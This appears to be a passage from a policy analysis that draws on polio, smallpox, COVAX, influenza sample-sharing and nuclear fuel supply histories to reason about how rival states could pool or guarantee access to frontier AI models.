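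American scientists wondered whether they could believe Soviet numbers. John Paul, a polio expert at Yale, suggested to both the World Health Organization (WHO) and Chumakov that the WHO send his colleague Dorothy Horstmann to check. She spent from late August to mid-October 1959 in Poland, Czechoslovakia and several Soviet republics. She saw no reason to doubt how Soviet doctors tracked polio cases, and she judged the vaccine safe. She would not say how well it worked, because many of the children had already had Salk's vaccine and too little time had passed.

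The arrangement suited both sides because the inspector came from the country that had doubts but travelled for an organisation to which both countries belonged. Her visit did not persuade everyone. At a later conference in Washington, an American scientist questioned the Soviet data in front of the Soviet delegates, and one of them replied that people in the Soviet Union loved their children too. In May 1960, 73 foreign scientists from 19 countries went to Moscow to discuss the results. A WHO expert committee supported live vaccines the same year, and the United States licensed Sabin's in 1962.

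Some Soviet scientists were just as suspicious of the Americans. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician whose government had sent him to Moscow to assess Sabin's vaccine, met virologists there who opposed it. They argued that Americans had tested Salk's vaccine on their own people but were unwilling to do the same with Sabin's, so it was probably dangerous. A few thought it was a plot to kill Soviet children. Boda's delegation recommended the vaccine to Budapest and kept quiet about the dispute.

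### What each side gained from polio cooperation

The Soviet Union got a vaccine that cost 10 kopecks for three doses, one-fortieth of the four roubles for Salk's. It gave Hungary 2.5 million doses and supplied Ghana, Niger and Cambodia. It also took some of the credit. In June 1959 an article in the newspaper *Izvestia* blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials and could leave readers thinking Smorodintsev had invented the vaccine. Sabin demanded a correction, and Soviet delegates apologised at a WHO meeting. In 1967 an official Soviet booklet again described the vaccine without mentioning Sabin.

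The United States got the results of a trial it could not have run, and it used the vaccine for three decades. The bargain worked because Sabin had the strains Chumakov needed, and Chumakov had access to children and a state willing to vaccinate them, which Sabin lacked. But the children carried nearly all the risk, and the first to be vaccinated were orphans who had no say.

Neither government stood to gain much by ending the cooperation. Once Soviet institutes could grow the strains, the United States had nothing left to withhold, and the Soviet Union wanted to publish its results because they made the country look good. When the Soviet health ministry ordered 90 million doses of the new vaccine in 1959, it continued to make some of Salk's in case the new one failed.

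### The campaign against smallpox

Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy minister who had received the polio applications, also started the campaign to eradicate smallpox, which he proposed at the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis in 1958. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*, but travellers could bring it back, so the government had to keep vaccinating everyone. According to the WHO's official history, in *Development of the Global Programme, 1958-1966*, Zhdanov argued that every country free of smallpox would have to keep paying for vaccination as long as the disease survived anywhere. Eradication would therefore save money for rich countries as well as lives in poor ones.

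The Soviet Union offered the WHO 25 million doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, which keeps much better in hot countries than liquid vaccine. Cuba gave liquid vaccine. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* describes how the WHO put the donations into an account and distributed them to countries that began campaigns. In this simple pool, the donors gave up the right to choose who received their vaccine.

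Little came of it for several years, which *Smallpox Eradication* attributes to a lack of staff and money. The WHO was spending a fifth or more of its funds on malaria, and the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson recalled in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that its director-general, Marcelino Candau, did not believe anyone could eradicate a disease. The assembly nevertheless voted money for an intensified programme in 1966 and set a target of ten years. The programme started on 1 January 1967 under Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year, but governments reported only 131,789 cases in 1967, about one in a hundred infections.

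The two superpowers divided much of the work. The United States provided almost all the foreign help in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union contributed mainly vaccine. Early on, no more than a tenth of the vaccine that affected countries made or received met the required standard. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter of the official history, describes how the WHO responded by setting up reference centres, testing samples and sending consultants to the producers. A health ministry in Africa or Asia could then judge a batch by its test results, regardless of its view of the donor.

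The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, less than a year after the target date, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. It had killed some 300 million people since 1900.

### The Soviet smallpox weapon

During the same years, the Soviet Union was preparing to use smallpox as a weapon. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* examines why the Soviet government decided at about the same time to establish a large programme of its own.

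In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. The Soviet authorities kept the outbreak secret. In *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002), American researchers published a translation of the official investigation, with an analysis suggesting that the virus may have come from an open-air weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Pyotr Burgasov, a general and former senior Soviet health official, supported this explanation. The Los Angeles Times (2002) quoted him as saying that 400 grams of a smallpox preparation had exploded on the island, and that the virus infected a young technician on a research ship within 15 kilometres of the island. He remembered telephoning the head of the KGB about the incident.

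Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence linking the first patient to a test circumstantial. Ken Alibek, once deputy director of the organisation that ran much of the weapons programme, said that Soviet scientists turned smallpox into a weapon in the 1980s. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* repeats his claim but adds that very little information exists about how far the work went. Soviet work on smallpox weapons is much better established than what happened at Aralsk.

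The Soviet Union donated vaccine against a disease while it was developing the same disease as a weapon. The cooperation didn't require the two states to trust each other in general, and it didn't end their competition. No one can tell whether the United States would have continued if it had known about the tests.

Eradication also made smallpox a more dangerous weapon. Once the disease was gone, countries stopped vaccinating, and each new generation grew up without immunity. The joint programme had removed a protection that both sides shared, which benefited the side with a secret stock of the virus. If members of an AI pool gave up their own security tools because the shared model was better, a member that had studied how to defeat the model would gain a similar advantage.

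### COVAX and its promise of two billion doses

When COVID-19 appeared, the WHO and its partners wanted to keep the richest governments from buying all the vaccine. In 2020 they created COVAX to buy doses for many countries together, under contracts with several manufacturers so that no member depended on one vaccine succeeding. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. Doses would first go out roughly in proportion to population, until each country had enough for a fifth of its people, and after that need would count for more.

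Membership was voluntary, and members could also buy vaccine on their own. China joined in October 2020. The United States stayed out under President Trump and joined in January 2021 under President Biden. Russia never joined.

COVAX aimed to have two billion doses by the end of 2021. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists the deals meant to supply them. COVAX had an advance purchase agreement for 170 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine and an agreement with the Serum Institute of India for another 200 million, which together made up less than a fifth of the target. For most of the rest it had weaker promises, such as a "memorandum of understanding" for 500 million doses from Johnson & Johnson and a "statement of intent" for 200 million from Sanofi and GSK. It also had an option on up to 900 million more doses from India, and first refusal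 on over a billion doses of vaccines still in development.

Early in 2021, *Public health round-up* in the WHO's bulletin still reported that COVAX was on track for at least two billion doses that year. But COVAX owned no factories, could not force suppliers to deliver, and had to wait for doses behind governments with money.

### The shortfall of 2021

Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for far more doses than they needed, and the manufacturers supplied them first. *More Pain, More Gain!* reports that the companies had delivered little more than 32 million, or 13 per cent, of the about 238 million doses in COVAX's first two allocations, which were due by May 2021.

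India's decision to halt exports made matters worse. One Indian manufacturer was to provide nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supply, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. In March 2021 a huge wave of infections hit India and the government stopped vaccine exports, which left COVAX 90 million doses short. India had still exported 66.37 million doses by late April, according to *Addressing Different Needs*, some through COVAX, some as sales and some as gifts under a programme called Vaccine Maitri ("vaccine friendship"). The government stopped exports because its own people were dying, and there is no reason to think another government would have acted differently.

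By the end of 2021, COVAX had delivered 957 million doses, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. This was less than half its target and just under 10 per cent of the 9.72 billion doses that people had received worldwide. Low-income countries had received only 73 million doses from all sources, less than 1 per cent of the worldwide total. Contracts with high-income members reserved a fifth of COVAX's supply for them. COVAX shipped its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, *COVID-19 Vaccines* reports.

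China, Russia and the United States also supplied vaccine separately. China and Russia dealt mainly with individual governments, and China sold far more than it gave away. The United States kept most of its early production for Americans. In June 2021 it promised 500 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, and it sent most of its donations through COVAX. A government that gives vaccine directly can choose the recipient and get public credit for the gift. It has less choice and gets less credit when it gives through a pool, which is one reason to expect rivals to keep some of their gifts outside any shared arrangement.

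### Judging COVAX

Critics differ about what went wrong. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* argues that the main problem was rich countries buying vaccines separately. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*, a study based on documents and interviews, also points to patents, which let manufacturers limit supply. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked other governments to suspend intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines. More than 100 countries eventually agreed, but COVAX took no firm position. Soviet institutes never faced a patent obstacle with the polio vaccine because Sabin had given his strains away. A waiver alone would probably have done little to increase COVID-19 vaccine supply in the spring of 2021, because a new factory also needs equipment and trained staff.

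People inside COVAX could be blunt as well. "COVAX has not been a big success", one participant told the interviewers.

COVAX's defenders also have a good case. It began with little money, after some governments had already started to buy vaccines, and it could not overrule a state that stopped exports. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies, according to the WHO and Gavi, the vaccine alliance. It supplied about three-quarters of the doses that low-income countries received. Gavi credits it with preventing an estimated 2.7 million deaths in the poorer member countries. That estimate comes from a model, since nobody can observe what would have happened without COVAX, but it is hard to believe that those countries would have done better by bidding alone against Germany and Japan.

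COVAX roughly reached its 2021 target two years late, when doses did less good. A dose in the spring of 2021 could protect a nurse who had never been exposed to the virus, but by 2023 most people had already had the disease, a vaccine or both. Even at the end of 2022, only about 22 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. Governments have since argued over guaranteeing poorer countries a share of vaccines in talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

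### Why polio and smallpox went better

| | Polio | Smallpox | COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Low once Soviet institutes could grow the strains | Good vaccine was short at first | Severe through most of 2021 |
| Timing | Both countries already had Salk's vaccine | The main donors had no smallpox at home | Every member wanted doses in the same months |
| Military value | Small, but the Defense Department checked | Small for the vaccine, large for the virus | Small |
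| Dependence on one supplier | Ended with the transfer of the strains | Two large donors and many smaller ones | Nearly three-quarters of early supply from one manufacturer |
| Visible results | Cases fell within a season | One country after another became free of the disease | Late deliveries, and deaths prevented that only a model can count |

Washington could let polio strains go to Moscow because they had little military value, which fits the argument that states worry less about a rival's relative gains when the rival cannot use them in war. Military value does not explain why COVAX struggled, since a COVID-19 vaccine was no more useful to an army than a polio vaccine. Many of the governments that outbid COVAX for doses were also helping to fund it.

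Scarcity and timing explain more. The Soviet Union could send smallpox vaccine abroad without leaving its own citizens exposed to an epidemic, but in April 2021 every dose India exported was one that an Indian would not get that week. In the repeated game, the supplier suddenly had much more to gain from breaking the deal. Three cases are not enough to separate the effect of scarcity from that of timing, because COVAX suffered from both at once. But they suggest that a pool is likely to run into trouble when its main supplier and its other members need the same thing at the same time.

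Soviet leaders could point to a summer without the usual rise in polio, which made the programme worth continuing for its own sake. An AI pool that prevented cyberattacks would struggle to show results, as COVAX did, because people can't see the attacks it prevented. It would do better to count things people can check, such as flaws found and repaired.

### Who gets the computing power

A pool could copy a frontier model's weights for every member without leaving less for the others, as with Sabin's polio strains. But the chips needed to run the model are scarce, as COVAX's doses were. A pool that promised everyone access without addressing computing power could repeat COVAX's experience, with members waiting a long time to use a model they have a right to.

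Giving members the weights would not be enough for a state that is short of chips. Chumakov's institute could use the polio strains because the Soviet Union had factories to make the vaccine.

Computing power also differs from vaccine. A dose protects one person for months or years, whereas a chip that serves a hospital in the morning can serve a bank in the afternoon. The pool therefore has to divide its capacity again every day, which makes an unfair decision easier to correct. But unused chip time cannot be stored for an emergency, as vaccine can. Members can instead fill some machines with work that can wait, such as long research jobs, and interrupt it when something urgent comes up.

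The rule for sharing affects how much each member gets. Suppose the pool can handle 100 units of work a day. The host state, which houses the computers, wants 60, a second member wants 60 and a third wants 30. If the host serves itself first, it gets 60 and the others divide the remaining 40. If everyone gets the same fraction of what it wants, the host and the second member get 40 each and the third gets 20.

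Suppose that someone discovers a serious flaw in widely used software and every member's demand doubles. A host that serves itself first takes all 100 units and leaves nothing for the others. Equal fractions still give the members 40, 40 and 20, but each now gets only a third of what it wants. By breaking the equal-fractions rule and serving itself first, the host could gain 20 units on an ordinary day and 60 in the emergency. Its temptation to do so therefore grows when the other members most need it to keep its word, as happened between India and COVAX.

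Equal fractions also reward exaggeration. If the second member claims to want 120 units on an ordinary day when it wants 60, its share rises from 40 to 57. Fixed shares would prevent this, but the members would have to agree on them. Shares based on population, like those in COVAX's first round, would give China about four times as much as the United States. The US government would be very unlikely to accept that for computers on American soil. Shares based on payment would favour whoever has the most money, which COVAX was meant to prevent.

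The members could also set priorities by type of work instead of by state. Sabin's vaccine protected some people who never took it, and fixing a flaw in Linux likewise protects every member, no matter which one asked for the search. In an emergency, a pool could run such work first and divide the remaining computing capacity by fixed shares. The host would have less reason to resist, because much of the capacity it gave up would also protect its own systems. Work on software that only one member uses would have to wait for that member's share.

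## Exchanging virus samples and health data for benefits

Every influenza vaccine starts with a virus taken from someone's nose or throat, often in a country that makes no vaccine. Governments have sent such samples abroad since the mid-20th century, and for most of that time they got little but scientific advice in return. After Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu in 2007, the WHO's members agreed on what vaccine manufacturers should provide in exchange for samples. In late 2026 they were still arguing over how to extend that agreement to other diseases.

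### The influenza network

Influenza viruses change so fast that last winter's vaccine may not work against this winter's virus. In 1952 the WHO set up a network of laboratories to track the changes. It now includes more than 140 national laboratories in over 120 countries.

Doctors swab patients, and a national laboratory identifies the flu viruses and sends some of them, especially unusual ones, to a larger centre. The centres in Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing do most of this work. Scientists there infect ferrets with the virus in the current vaccine, collect the antibodies they produce and test whether these still block the new viruses. If they don't, the vaccine probably needs changing. Twice a year, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one, experts compare the results and recommend viruses for the next vaccine. The network also develops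 candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers can use as starting material, and shares them with governments and companies, according to WHO's *Influenza*. Manufacturers then need about six months to make the vaccine.

The network worked across the Cold War divide, though with gaps. The Soviet Union left the WHO in 1949 but returned in the later 1950s and contributed viruses. In late 1977 it reported an outbreak of H1N1, a type of influenza that had disappeared 20 years earlier, so few people under 20 were immune. American manufacturers put the Soviet virus into their vaccine for the winter of 1978. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many scientists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established where.

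China was the largest gap in the WHO's influenza surveillance. The People's Republic did not belong to the WHO during the 1957 pandemic, and the virus spread there for about two months, a third of the time it takes to make a vaccine, before foreign laboratories learned of it from an outbreak in Hong Kong.

Sending samples required little of a government, and one that stopped would have risked a vaccine that did not match the viruses circulating in its own country. But a vaccine recommendation is useful only to a country that can make or buy the vaccine.

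### Indonesia's refusal

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a bird influenza virus that had killed about four in five of the Indonesians known to have caught it. No country had recorded more human deaths from it. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from a virus Indonesia had given to the WHO's network. Under WHO guidance, laboratories were supposed to ask the country of origin before passing a virus on to outsiders, but nobody had asked Indonesia. In a pandemic, richer countries would probably buy the vaccine first.

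Supari also suggested that someone might use the viruses to make biological weapons. Some H5N1 gene sequences were in a restricted database at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Indonesia claimed ownership of the viruses under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that gives states control over the genetic resources on their territory. Critics replied that a country that withholds samples endangers everyone, itself included, because nobody else can tell whether the virus has begun to spread easily between people. They were right, and that danger also gave Indonesia its bargaining power. H5N1 viruses from other countries and the older Indonesian strain that manufacturers already held could not replace fresh samples from the country with the most deaths.

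The refusal worked slowly, as the WHO's members opened talks in 2007 and took four years to finish them. Before they finished, a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, and rich countries had already ordered most of the vaccine. The WHO distributed 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

### The Framework of 2011

The WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011. It rests on two standard contracts. The first covers transfers between laboratories in the network and tells them not to seek patents on the samples. The second covers everyone else who receives the samples. In the text that the WHO put before its members, a manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral medicines must choose at least two of six commitments:

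- Donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it.
- Reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.
- Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine.
- Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
- License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
- License it without charge to those manufacturers or to the WHO.

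A footnote allows the two vaccine shares to vary between 5 and 20 per cent. A company that chose the first two commitments at the standard rate and made 100 million doses a month would give away 10 million, sell the WHO another 10 million cheaply and do as it liked with the remaining 80 million. But a company can instead choose to grant licences and promise no vaccine. Recipients may normally pass samples only to others who have signed, and disputes that can't be settled by negotiation go to binding arbitration.

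Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year towards it, half of what it cost to run when governments negotiated the Framework. Health Policy Watch reported that, for 2018 to 2022, the WHO's board allocated 70 per cent of this money to preparing for a pandemic and 30 per cent to responding to one. A country that contributes samples can therefore get a better laboratory even if no pandemic comes.

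By December 2025 the WHO had collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and signed more than 100 supply contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts cover about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. If the world's factories made four billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, the WHO would get about 440 million. COVAX managed a similar share of the world's doses in 2021, but the WHO would not have to start by bidding against rich governments.

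### What has been tested

The payments have been arriving for more than a decade, though Health Policy Watch reported in 2017 that some were late. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so the WHO has never called for the vaccine.

The greatest doubt is whether a manufacturer's own government would let the doses leave the country. In 2009 Australia made the manufacturer CSL supply Australians before it filled an American order. The supply contracts bind only companies, and an arbitration decided a year later would not provide any doses in the meantime.

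The United States and China have a mixed record of sharing samples. In March 2013 China reported human infections with H7N9, another bird influenza, and published the gene sequences the same day. American scientists began building a vaccine virus from the sequences before they received a sample. But in August 2018, during the two countries' trade dispute, the New York Times reported that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, despite repeated requests. The Framework calls for governments to share samples quickly but sets no penalty for those that don't.

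WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* also has narrow coverage, excluding seasonal influenza and all diseases other than influenza. Its contracts apply to physical samples, and a 2019 amendment extended them to some indirect uses of those samples. But a laboratory that has a virus's genetic sequence can start work without a sample, as H7N9 showed.

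### GISAID and its terms

A gene sequence is a text file that anyone with a copy can pass on. Scientists who published the sequence of a new virus used to risk a better-equipped laboratory publishing an analysis of it before they did. Many therefore kept their data private or in closed databases such as the one at Los Alamos. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, gave them an option between publishing their data openly and restricting it in these ways.

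GISAID is free to use, but users must identify themselves and accept an agreement. They must credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the sample, try to work with them, and share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms. Contributors keep their rights in the data. GenBank, the main American database, lets anyone download sequences without registering. GISAID's terms won the trust of scientists in many countries that would not have used GenBank, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it gathered more than 17 million sequences of the virus.

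Contributors get credit and perhaps a joint paper in return for sharing sequences. GISAID's terms don't require a company that designs a vaccine from a sequence to give anything to the sequence's country of origin.

Somebody also has to enforce the terms, and scientists have long complained that they can't tell who makes decisions at GISAID or how to appeal them. In 2009 GISAID had a dispute over money and control with the Swiss institute that ran its database, and the institute disconnected the database from GISAID's website. In 2021 hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus sequences to go into fully open databases.

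The sharpest dispute came in March 2023, when an international group of scientists downloaded sequences from GISAID that Chinese researchers had obtained from swabs of the Huanan market in Wuhan. Many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped there. The group contacted the Chinese researchers, and the files soon disappeared from view. When the group published its analysis, which found genetic material from raccoon dogs in samples that also contained the virus, GISAID suspended the scientists' access, saying they had broken its rules on collaboration. The scientists denied this. GISAID, which had both made the accusation and ruled on it, later restored their access.

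### The first coronavirus sequences

Chinese laboratories had sequenced most or all of the new coronavirus's genome by the first days of January 2020. On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its sequence on 5 January, and his Australian colleague Edward Holmes put it online on 11 January with Zhang's consent. The next day, the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" and China officially shared sequences through GISAID.

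Lili Ren, a researcher in Beijing, had submitted a nearly complete sequence to the American database GenBank even earlier, on 28 December 2019, according to documents that a committee of the US House of Representatives released in 2024. GenBank asked her for missing technical details, never received them and did not publish the sequence.

The delay mattered because others could act on the data at once. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled their vaccine's design on 13 January, two days after Holmes posted the sequence. Chinese officials maintain that they shared the sequence promptly, and by the standards of earlier epidemics they did, but a delay of a week or more is long at the start of a pandemic.

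China has been slower to share data about the origin of the virus. The market swabs were taken in early 2020, and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in 2023 that China should have shared the results three years earlier. In June 2025 the WHO's scientific advisers were still asking for hundreds of sequences from early patients. China also benefits when a sequence helps to make a vaccine, but it could face blame and demands for compensation over evidence about the origin.

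Countries that share health data quickly can also suffer for it. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had barred travellers from southern Africa.

### The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. Article 12 applies the Framework's idea to any virus or other pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Governments would share samples and sequences rapidly, and "participating manufacturers" would sign contracts with the WHO.

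In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, medicines and tests as it made them. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and reserve the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is hostile to the deal but quotes its text, notes that governments have not yet defined a participating manufacturer. Until they do, nobody can say how many doses 20 per cent would be.

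They left that and most other practical matters to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. They were due to finish it by May 2026, missed the deadline and gave themselves another year. The agreement can't open for signature until the annex is ready, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though the negotiators said they had made significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March 2027.

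The United States, the most important absentee, stopped negotiating in early 2025 and left the WHO on 22 January 2026. American companies could still sign supply contracts, but no treaty would oblige the US government to allow the doses to be exported. Argentina has also decided to leave the WHO. In the committee vote of May 2025, 124 countries approved the agreement, none opposed it, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. China supported it.

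### What divides the negotiators

Developing countries want every user of the samples or sequences to register and sign a standard contract. Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, says more than 80 governments, representing 75 per cent of the world's population, support this demand. In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026), the intergovernmental South Centre objected that the March 2026 draft obliged states to share their pathogens but let companies choose whether to join. It argued that this broke Article 12, which puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits "on an equal footing".

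The European Union and other richer members worry about speed. Americo Zampetti, the EU's negotiator, warned in September that ideological polarisation could wreck the agreement, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*.

*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the model each side presented in July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data would stay in the country or region they came from. A user would register once with a central catalogue, which would send each request to wherever the data were. The analysis would run there, and only the results would leave. Manufacturers would also have to sign contracts with the WHO to set aside 10 per cent of their products for donation and 10 per cent for sale at cost. The African countries answer the objection that federated analysis would be slow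 by saying that a similar European system across 22 countries can reply to queries in 5 to 30 minutes.

The EU's "hybrid" model builds on scientists' existing practice of sharing sequences on many platforms, as they did in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Physical samples would go through a WHO network of laboratories. The obligations would be binding but would vary by type of user and between ordinary times and emergencies. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that the model would still allow sequences to be obtained from databases with anonymous access. A company could download a sequence there with no record of the download, make a vaccine from it and owe nothing.

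Knowledge Ecology International, an American campaign group, thinks both sides are wrong to tie the benefits to access to pathogens and their sequences. It argues that companies will often be able to get these elsewhere and will then have little reason to sign. It wants governments to refuse to register pandemic products or allow their sale unless the manufacturer has a supply agreement with the WHO. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes a partial answer from Pakistan's delegate, who argued in November that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. This gives a careful company a good reason to join in ordinary times, but a weak one in an emergency, when governments will forgive a great deal in a company that has a vaccine.

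### Who bears the risk

In all these cases, one side delivers first and bears the risk that the other won't reciprocate. Indonesia handed over its virus before anyone had made a vaccine from it, and the vaccine's owner could then decide who got the vaccine.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a country loses 2 units of value each year by contributing samples, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an emergency in any year, and that the promised help would then be worth 50 units. If the country were certain to get the help, the promise would be worth an average of 5 units a year. The country breaks even if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the supplier will keep its word, and does better to keep its samples if it thinks the chance is lower.

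The supplier faces a different calculation when the emergency comes. If it breaks its promise, the contributors stop contributing. Let v be what their contributions are worth to it in each future round, s the share of that value it could get elsewhere, and δ, as before, the weight it puts on the next round. By breaking its promise it loses

δ(1 − s)v / (1 − δ)

and it will keep the promise out of self-interest only if this is at least as much as delivery would cost it. With δ = 0.9, v = 4 and nothing available elsewhere, the loss is 36. A supplier for whom delivery costs 30 would keep its word. If it could get half the value elsewhere, the loss would be only 18, and it would not. In this example the threat fails as soon as the supplier can replace more than a sixth of what it receives.

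The quarrel over anonymous databases therefore matters a great deal, because every open copy of a sequence raises s. A promise to deliver only in a pandemic is also weak, because it falls due when delivery requires the greatest sacrifice. The Framework's yearly payments reduce the contributors' risk because contributors get something back without waiting for an emergency and can see at once if the money stops.

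### What a state could contribute to an AI pool

A state that uses a rival's model could offer something in return and threaten to withhold it if the supplier cut off access. The threat works only if losing the contribution would hurt the supplier. The state could respond faster to a breach with hosted access than with pandemic vaccines, because it benefits from the model every day. It would notice a breach within hours and could stop contributing the same day.

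| Contribution | What an American supplier would gain | Could it do without? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warning of attacks and failures on systems it can't see | Only in part |
| Evaluation results | Tests in other languages and on unfamiliar equipment | Mostly, by hiring its own testers |
| Data | A model that does better in medicine or industry | Yes, once it has trained on the data |
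| Computing power | Capacity to train models or serve users | Not quickly, if it has come to rely on it |
| Energy | Electricity for data centres | Not quickly, because new supply takes years to build |

Incident reports are the closest AI equivalent of virus samples. Old reports soon lose their value, so the state supplying model access has a reason to keep the contributor happy. An American laboratory has records of what people do with its own model, but it can't see when a Chinese model fails inside a Chinese power company. A report of that failure could warn the laboratory of a problem that its own next model might share. However, a state that reports an incident admits a weakness to its rival and may suffer for it, as South Africa did after reporting Omicron. The reporting channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 will have to overcome the reluctance this creates.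 Reports from allies could also replace some of China's, because criminals attack many countries in similar ways.

A contributor of data has much less leverage after the first delivery. A hospital system could offer millions of scans, but the supplier would keep what its model had learned from them even if the hospitals sent no more. The African solution of keeping the data at home is hard to apply to AI. To train on data that stay in China, an American company would have to send its model there, and whoever ran the computers might copy the weights. A state could instead deliver data in small batches, so that it never risks much at once, or offer data that go out of date.

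Computing power and energy are the strongest contributions because the owner can switch them off. A Gulf state with large data centres and cheap electricity could seriously harm an American company that had moved a fifth of its work there. China is in a worse position. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but can't send it across the Pacific, and it is short of the chips to turn it into computing power at home. Its best-known means of pressure, control over the supply of rare earth metals, is not a contribution to a pool.

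A group of user states could also borrow Knowledge Ecology International's proposal and bargain with access to their markets instead of their data. They could license AI companies to sell to their citizens only if the companies guaranteed access in an emergency. India or the European Union could threaten to withhold licenses because American developers earn money there. China would have little leverage, since Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to sell to Chinese customers.

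## Protecting users against a cut-off

A user state with no leverage over its supplier needs another way to protect its access. Buyers of nuclear fuel have sought such protection since the 1950s through long-term contracts, shares in foreign fuel plants and international fuel reserves. Users of two American AI models had none of these protections in June 2026, and they lost access the same day the US government ordered the cut-off.

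### Atoms for Peace

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that splits easily, and an enrichment plant raises this to between 3 and 5 per cent. The same kind of plant can raise it to 90 per cent, which is enough for a bomb. The United States had a reason to sell fuel on generous terms, because a country that could rely on buying it had less need to build its own plant.

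In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but it did not become the fuel bank he had described. The United States preferred to deal with each country separately. Its Atoms for Peace programme offered reactors, training and fuel to governments that promised not to use them for weapons and to allow inspections.

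A buyer who accepted had to trust future American governments, because a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two for 40 years or more, and it only runs on certain kinds of fuel.

### India's reactors at Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. General Electric built them, and they began producing electricity in 1969. India promised to use only American enriched uranium there, which left it with a single supplier.

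In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, not from Tarapur. Congress still responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which gave countries like India two years to open all their nuclear sites to inspection or lose American fuel sales. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not change a contract signed in 1963.

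The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, unanimously rejected two shipments of fuel to India's Tarapur plant in May 1980. President Carter overruled it. Congress could block the shipments only if both houses voted against them. The House did, by 298 to 98, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. Neither government wanted to repeat the dispute, so in 1982 they agreed that France would supply the fuel instead of the United States and that inspections at Tarapur would continue.

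France stopped supplying fuel when the original agreement ran out in 1993, because by then France also required inspection of every nuclear site in India. China sent fuel in 1995, and Russia did so in 2001 over the objections of most other nuclear exporters. India kept Tarapur running because other countries could make the same fuel, and because it had eight years between its nuclear test and the French takeover to find one. Both helped India much more than the contract did.

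India remembered this when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States, whose text the two governments settled in 2007. Washington promised to support an Indian stockpile large enough to cover interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed anyway, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. Either side must give a year's notice to end the agreement. But when President Bush sent the agreement to Congress in September 2008, he called the fuel promises political commitments that it did not make legally binding.

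### Iran's share in Eurodif

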